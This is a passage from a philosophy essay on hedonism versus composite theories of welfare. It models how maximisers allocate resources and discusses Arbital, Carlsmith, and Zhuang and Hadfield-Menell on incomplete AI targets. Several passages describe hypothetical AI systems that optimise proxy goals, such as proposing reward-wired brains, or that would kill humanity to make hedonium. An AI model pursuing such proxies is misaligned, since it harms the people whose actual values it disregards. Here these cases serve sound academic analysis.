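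But the rival theory may have no such ceiling. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calls a view "unbounded" if there is no limit in principle to how much value a future could contain. If value on the rival theory rises in direct proportion to the number of galaxies, one galaxy provides only a hundred-billionth of the possible value. The compromise then gains 0.4 of a hundred-billionth and loses 0.6 of a hundred-billionth, so she should convert that galaxy too. To avoid this, she would have to think that one galaxy is nearly enough, or that she shouldn't simply choose the option that scores highest on average. The second view might be reasonable when the decision is irreversible and she could learn more by waiting.

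Bostrom proposes much the same compromise without appealing to uncertainty. He supposes, in a passage quoted in Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), that a superintelligent machine has worked out that the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine would probably kill us all, since running existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom would prefer to keep the Milky Way as a preserve for humans and other animals and let the rest of the accessible universe become hedonium. He thinks someone could choose this and still place great weight on morality, because it would sacrifice only a very small fraction of the total pleasure.

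Häggström disagrees. He thinks what happens in the other galaxies can't excuse what happens in ours, because it is the same either way. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Excusing that loss because it is a small fraction would be like excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive. If hedonism is true and total welfare is what counts, he is right, and choosing the preserve would be worse than every crime in history combined.

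He also admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve. Self-interest may explain some of its appeal, because it saves us and our descendants. But if someone would also want a preserve for strangers in another galaxy, knowing that hedonium there would contain far more pleasure, they don't believe felt pleasure is all that matters.

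## How does a composite account change what is maximised?

Someone who would rather fill a galaxy with human lives than with hedonium, even though the hedonium would contain more pleasure, needs to maximise something other than total pleasure. She has to specify how the goods combine as well as which goods count, because two theories with the same list of goods can imply opposite uses of the same resources.

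### Sums and products

Suppose a maximiser has 100 units of resources, and each unit can produce either 5 units of pleasure or 2 units of knowledge. A literal hedonist produces only pleasure and gets 500 units. If she comes to believe that knowledge is also good in itself, and that welfare is the sum of pleasure and knowledge, *W* = *P* + *K*, she will still produce only pleasure, because each unit of resources adds 5 to the total when used for pleasure and only 2 when used for knowledge.

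Giving knowledge more weight doesn't produce a mixture either. If *W* = *P* + *wK*, a unit of resources devoted to knowledge adds 2*w*. She devotes all her resources to pleasure if *w* is below 2.5 and all of them to knowledge if *w* is above 2.5, which would fill the world with people like Crisp's joyless novelist.

Now suppose that welfare is the square root of the product, *W* = √(*P* × *K*). If she spends *x* units on pleasure, she gets 5*x* of pleasure and 2(100 − *x*) of knowledge, so her score is √(10*x*(100 − *x*)). This is highest when *x* is 50, which gives her 250 of pleasure, 100 of knowledge and a score of about 158. Spending everything on pleasure scores zero. Even if each unit produced ten times as much pleasure, she would still spend half her resources on knowledge, whereas a maximiser of the sum would spend everything on whichever good yields more per unit.

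A theory can recommend a mixture without treating a life that lacks one good as worthless. If each good has diminishing returns, so that *W* = √*P* + √*K*, she devotes about 71 units to pleasure and 29 to knowledge, for a score of 26.5. Devoting all 100 units to pleasure scores 22.4, which is 85% of the maximum. This fits the common judgement that Kagan's deceived businessman missed something important but still had a fairly good life.

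The outcome also depends on whether the formula applies to each life or to the whole world. Applied to world totals, the product allows the maximiser to create 250 units of pleasure in looped butterflies and 100 units of knowledge in scholars who never enjoy anything. She scores 158 although nobody has both goods. To rule this out, she has to calculate each individual's welfare before adding up the results.

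The formula then affects how many individuals she makes. With √(*P* × *K*), one life that uses all 100 units scores 158, and ten lives that use 10 units each also score 158 in total. With *P* × *K*, one large life scores 25,000 and ten small ones score 2,500 in total, so she should put everything into one life. With √*P* + √*K*, ten small lives score 84 in total and one large life scores 26.5, so she should make lives as small as she can. A theorist who chose among these formulas by thinking about ordinary people might never notice this difference.

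A formula that multiplies pleasure by knowledge can miss suffering. If *P* is pleasure minus suffering and *K* is knowledge, a mouse in agony that knows nothing scores zero, because its *K* is zero. It is safer to subtract suffering separately, as in *W* = √(*P* × *K*) − *S*, where *P* is now pleasure alone and *S* is suffering. A creature's pain then counts in full even if it has no pleasure or knowledge.

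### Requiring pleasure to belong to a life

A hedonist who dislikes the looped butterflies might keep pleasure as the only good but count it only when it belongs to a life. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* accepts that this would answer its main worry. But meeting the requirement may take very few resources. Suppose that a maximiser has 100 units of resources, that the simplest thing that counts as a life takes 8 of them, and that one life can hold unlimited pleasure. She creates one such life and uses the other 92 units to produce 460 units of pleasure for it, only 8% less than a literal hedonist would get. The result is a being in permanent bliss, with just enough memory and planning to count as having a life.

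If one life can hold at most 100 units of pleasure, she creates four lives and 340 units of pleasure. She creates more than one only because the first can hold no more pleasure, and each is still the simplest life that qualifies. Suppose instead that there is no such limit and she counts each life as good in itself. The 8 units of resources needed for a life could otherwise produce 40 units of pleasure. If she values a life at less than 40 units of pleasure, she again creates only one, and if she values it at more, she creates twelve and has only enough resources left for 20 units of pleasure among them.

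She could make the requirement stricter by demanding language, friendships and decades of memories. According to the essay, such conditions may exclude some animals. For example, if pleasure matters only in beings with beliefs and desires, the pleasure of simpler animals may not matter. A hedonist could avoid this by requiring each creature to have a life suited to its kind, but a maximiser would then create whichever kind needed the fewest resources for such a life, which might well be butterflies. Whichever version she adopts, she seems to have admitted that something besides pleasure matters in a life.

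Truth-adjusted hedonism has a similar weakness. Under the simple rule, a maximiser could create a mind that is endlessly delighted that two is an even number, because the belief is true and so the pleasure counts in full. If the rule also requires the truth to be worth enjoying, the mind could contemplate one beautiful proof for ever. If repeated enjoyments count for less, the maximiser could supply a series of slightly different proofs.

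Truth-adjusted hedonism may still give sensible verdicts on everyone who has ever lived, because people don't spend their lives taking pleasure in the fact that two is even. But a maximiser needs the theory to be sensible about any life she could create.

### Complexity of value

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an online article about giving goals to AI systems, treats this kind of problem as the normal case. Its thesis is that any fixed description of what an AI should bring about would need to contain a great deal of information to produce acceptable results. The thesis doesn't cover indirect instructions, such as telling the system to learn what people want.

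In the article's main example, someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. The person giving the instructions explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds information that the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

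Arbital also quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, which includes health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. People often try to shorten such lists by arguing that one good matters only as a means to another. Freedom does tend to make people happier, so someone with limited power who wanted to increase happiness might well give people more freedom. But someone with unlimited power who cared only about happiness could set every brain to maximum happiness directly, and would have no reason to give people freedom.

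The article also gives a mathematical version of the argument that complex sets of values far outnumber simple ones. Fewer than one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. This would be a strong argument if our values were like a random string. But most long strings that people write, such as English prose, can be compressed a good deal because they have patterns, and our values may have patterns too.

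The complexity of value thesis is about how hard it is to *specify* what is good, not how many things are good. A hedonist could accept it, because nobody knows how to define felt pleasure precisely enough for a machine to recognise it. One commenter on the article points out that even if everyone were certain they wanted only to maximise the amount of diamond, we still shouldn't commit irrevocably to a particular definition of diamond. So complexity in this sense is not evidence for a composite account of welfare.

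### Can losing one ingredient destroy most of the value?

Value may also be fragile. Arbital suggests that if a complete description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, an AI that had only 950 of them might produce none of the value instead of 95% of it. For example, if the missing 50 bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious, the AI could produce every other feature of a good life without anyone to experience it.

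In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky writes that losing any one of several dimensions of human value could make the future worthless. For example, people who never got bored might replay a single perfect experience for ever, and people who didn't care about reality might spend their lives in experience machines. These examples are controversial, and Carlsmith reports that some of his friends would be happy with either future.

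Carlsmith also reports Katja Grace's objection that all these cases involve very specific changes. Leaving consciousness out of a description changes the text only slightly, but it hugely changes the world described. The examples don't show that every small error is disastrous, and some small errors clearly aren't. Suppose the correct theory is √(*P* × *K*), and a maximiser mistakenly spends 55 units on pleasure and 45 on knowledge. She scores about 157 instead of 158, whereas she would score zero if she left out knowledge altogether.

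With a weighted sum, a small error in a weight can change the outcome completely and still do little harm. If the true weight of knowledge is 2.6 and she thinks it is 2.4, she buys only pleasure when she should have bought only knowledge, but by the true theory she still gets 500 out of a possible 520. Omitting an important good is usually a much worse mistake than getting its weight slightly wrong.

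Carlsmith sets out a more general argument for fragility. If a slightly wrong target stops tracking value outside familiar cases, the outcome that scores best on it may be no better than one chosen at random. He notes that we would need to say much more about when and why targets fail this way, and that the argument, if it works, also applies to disagreements among humans. Two hedonists with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure would want different kinds of hedonium, and each might regard the other's as worthless. So literal hedonism faces the same problem even though it values only one thing.

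### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about targets that omit some of what a person values. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. The person gives a robot a target that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving its score indefinitely.

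If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the target leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. If even a little of one remained, the robot could use it up to gain more of something it was told to increase. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest level might be tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which it is one:

1. However low a standard we set for the person's welfare, the possible states of the world that meet it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that if we change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
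2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, optimising an incomplete target eventually pushes the person's welfare below any standard we chose, whichever attributes the target includes.

Plain sums like *P* + *K* don't meet the closed-and-bounded condition when resources produce each good at a fixed rate, because a large enough gain in one good can always make up for a loss of the other. The condition tends to hold when goods have diminishing returns or when each additional unit takes more resources to produce.

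Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with 5 of each. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement quality, the total may rise at first, but it ends at about 14, with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others. The loss is serious but not catastrophic, because in this example pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

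For a theory of welfare, the second condition matters most. A person can't have much less than no friendship, so leaving friendship out of a target may do limited harm. But suffering can apparently always become worse or more widespread. If causing suffering made other goods slightly easier to produce, maximising a target that ignored suffering could do unlimited harm.

The paper also shows how to avoid the problem in theory. If the robot has to keep every unmentioned attribute at its present level, and its target gives the mentioned ones their correct value, any increase in its score is a real improvement. Someone using this rule could increase pleasure without first listing everything else that matters. But the robot would have to recognise and protect things that nobody had described to it.

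### Complex values and simple outcomes

Someone with complex values might not create a complex future. Imagine a man who values everything that people ordinarily value and also wants hedonium, which he cares about far more than all the rest together. He lives much like anyone else as long as nobody can make hedonium, but if he gained control of the universe, he would fill it with hedonium.

Something similar could happen to people with more ordinary values. Many things we want don't need a galaxy's resources. A person can use only so many friends, for example, but there may be no limit to how much pleasure the world could contain. Suppose one unit of resources buys one unit of either knowledge or pleasure. Each unit of knowledge is worth 10 units of pleasure, but only the first 10 units of knowledge have any value. Someone who maximises total value with 100 units of resources spends 10 on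 knowledge and 90 on pleasure. With a million units, she still spends 10 on knowledge and puts the remaining 99.999% into pleasure, so her future is almost the same as a literal hedonist's.

In that case, leaving knowledge out of the target would lose her only about 0.003% of the possible value. But this assumes that she adds the two goods. If she multiplied them, she would still devote very little of her resources to knowledge, but leaving it out would reduce the total value to zero. So a good that gets a negligible share of the resources can still be essential, depending on how the goods are combined.

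Simple goals can also have complex results. Natural selection favours only the spread of genes, and it produced rainforests. So we can't infer how many things someone values from how varied a world they would make. For the same reason, we can't rule out hedonium just by showing that human values are complicated.

### How narrow is the target?

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, ask how likely the future is to be close to the best we could achieve if nobody deliberately aims for that. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as one in which things go exceptionally well. By their definition, a future is half as good as the best if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best future and early human extinction.

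One proposal is that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A simple version has five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future then scores only about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them scores 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures score at least half of that. One low factor can make the whole score low, so a future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth gets only 0.033. If we averaged the factors instead, the same future would score 0.73.

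The model shows what would follow if value were a product, but it gives little reason to think that value is one. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it with an individual life, in which chronic pain or severe depression can spoil the life of someone who has everything else. The comparison is persuasive for suffering but less so for knowledge or achievement, since many people without much of either seem to have good lives.

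Even if value isn't calculated by multiplying goods together, only a narrow range of futures may achieve most of the value possible. On many theories, value rises in direct proportion to resources. This holds whether we add up pleasure or √(*P* × *K*) across lives, because twice the resources can support twice as many equally good lives. On such theories, a civilisation confined to one galaxy would miss nearly all of the possible value, however good it was. Using all the galaxies wouldn't be enough to achieve most of that value either, because a few uses of resources are probably far more valuable than the rest.

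Someone might instead think that value has an upper limit, and that a peaceful solar system full of happy people gets at least halfway to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this view can be demanding. Suppose that goods and bads have separate limits of equal size, and that we total them separately. If one star system of happiness gets halfway to the upper limit, one star system of misery gets halfway to the lower one. A civilisation that filled every galaxy with happiness and one star system with misery would then lose half of the possible value.

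Subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the limit would make the target much easier to hit, but the results would be strange. A million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of equally intense happiness would cancel out, and adding one happy star system would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one.

Most of these results are about scale and how we weigh good against bad, and don't depend much on how many ingredients welfare has. A composite account therefore need not have a narrower target than hedonism. A narrow target also isn't necessarily hard to hit. Forethought points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them.

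### Which mistake would cost more?

We can use the original 100 units of resources to compare the loss from aiming at literal pleasure when a composite theory is true with the loss from the opposite mistake. The table shows the percentage of the best possible score that each target achieves under each theory. Maximising the weighted sum, *P* + 4*K*, means putting all the resources into knowledge.

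| Target used | If literal hedonism is true | If the weighted sum is true | If the square root of the product is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure only | 100% | 63% | 0% |
| Weighted sum | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Square root of the product | 50% | 81% | 100% |

The product is the safest of these targets, because maximising it always achieves at least half of what is possible. The weighted sum is the riskiest, even though it is a composite. Someone who adopts a composite target as a precaution therefore needs one that produces a mixture.

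The product looks safe partly because the example assumes that she needs no more resources to produce pleasure alongside knowledge than without it. Suppose hedonium yields 5,000 units of pleasure per unit of resources, while pleasure in beings who also have knowledge takes as many resources as before. If literal hedonism is true, maximising the product now achieves 250 units of pleasure out of a possible 500,000, or 0.05%. Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise that the loss can be enormous in either direction, since a universe of blissful machines may be nearly worthless if knowledge and friendship matter, and a universe of rich human lives may forgo most of the possible value if only pleasure does.

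A comment in *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* notes that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be far better than today's world. Hedonium has no value if the product is the true theory, but people in the composite future would still enjoy their lives if hedonism is true. This is little comfort to a hedonist who wants to maximise total pleasure, because by her own standard the 499,750 missing units matter far more than the 250 she has.

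Comparing percentages also assumes that the best future is equally important on every theory, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find implausible. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If we always score the best possible future as 1, that discovery would have made any fixed amount of good count for less than a billionth as much on theories without an upper limit. It seems absurd that learning the universe's size should make those theories almost irrelevant to our decisions.

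A better reason to prefer a composite target while we are uncertain is that people who have knowledge and make their own decisions can discover that they were wrong and turn more of their resources into pleasure later. A universe of looped butterflies contains nobody who could change it. This advantage is greatest when waiting loses little and when the composite counts all suffering in full, since nobody can undo agony that has already happened.
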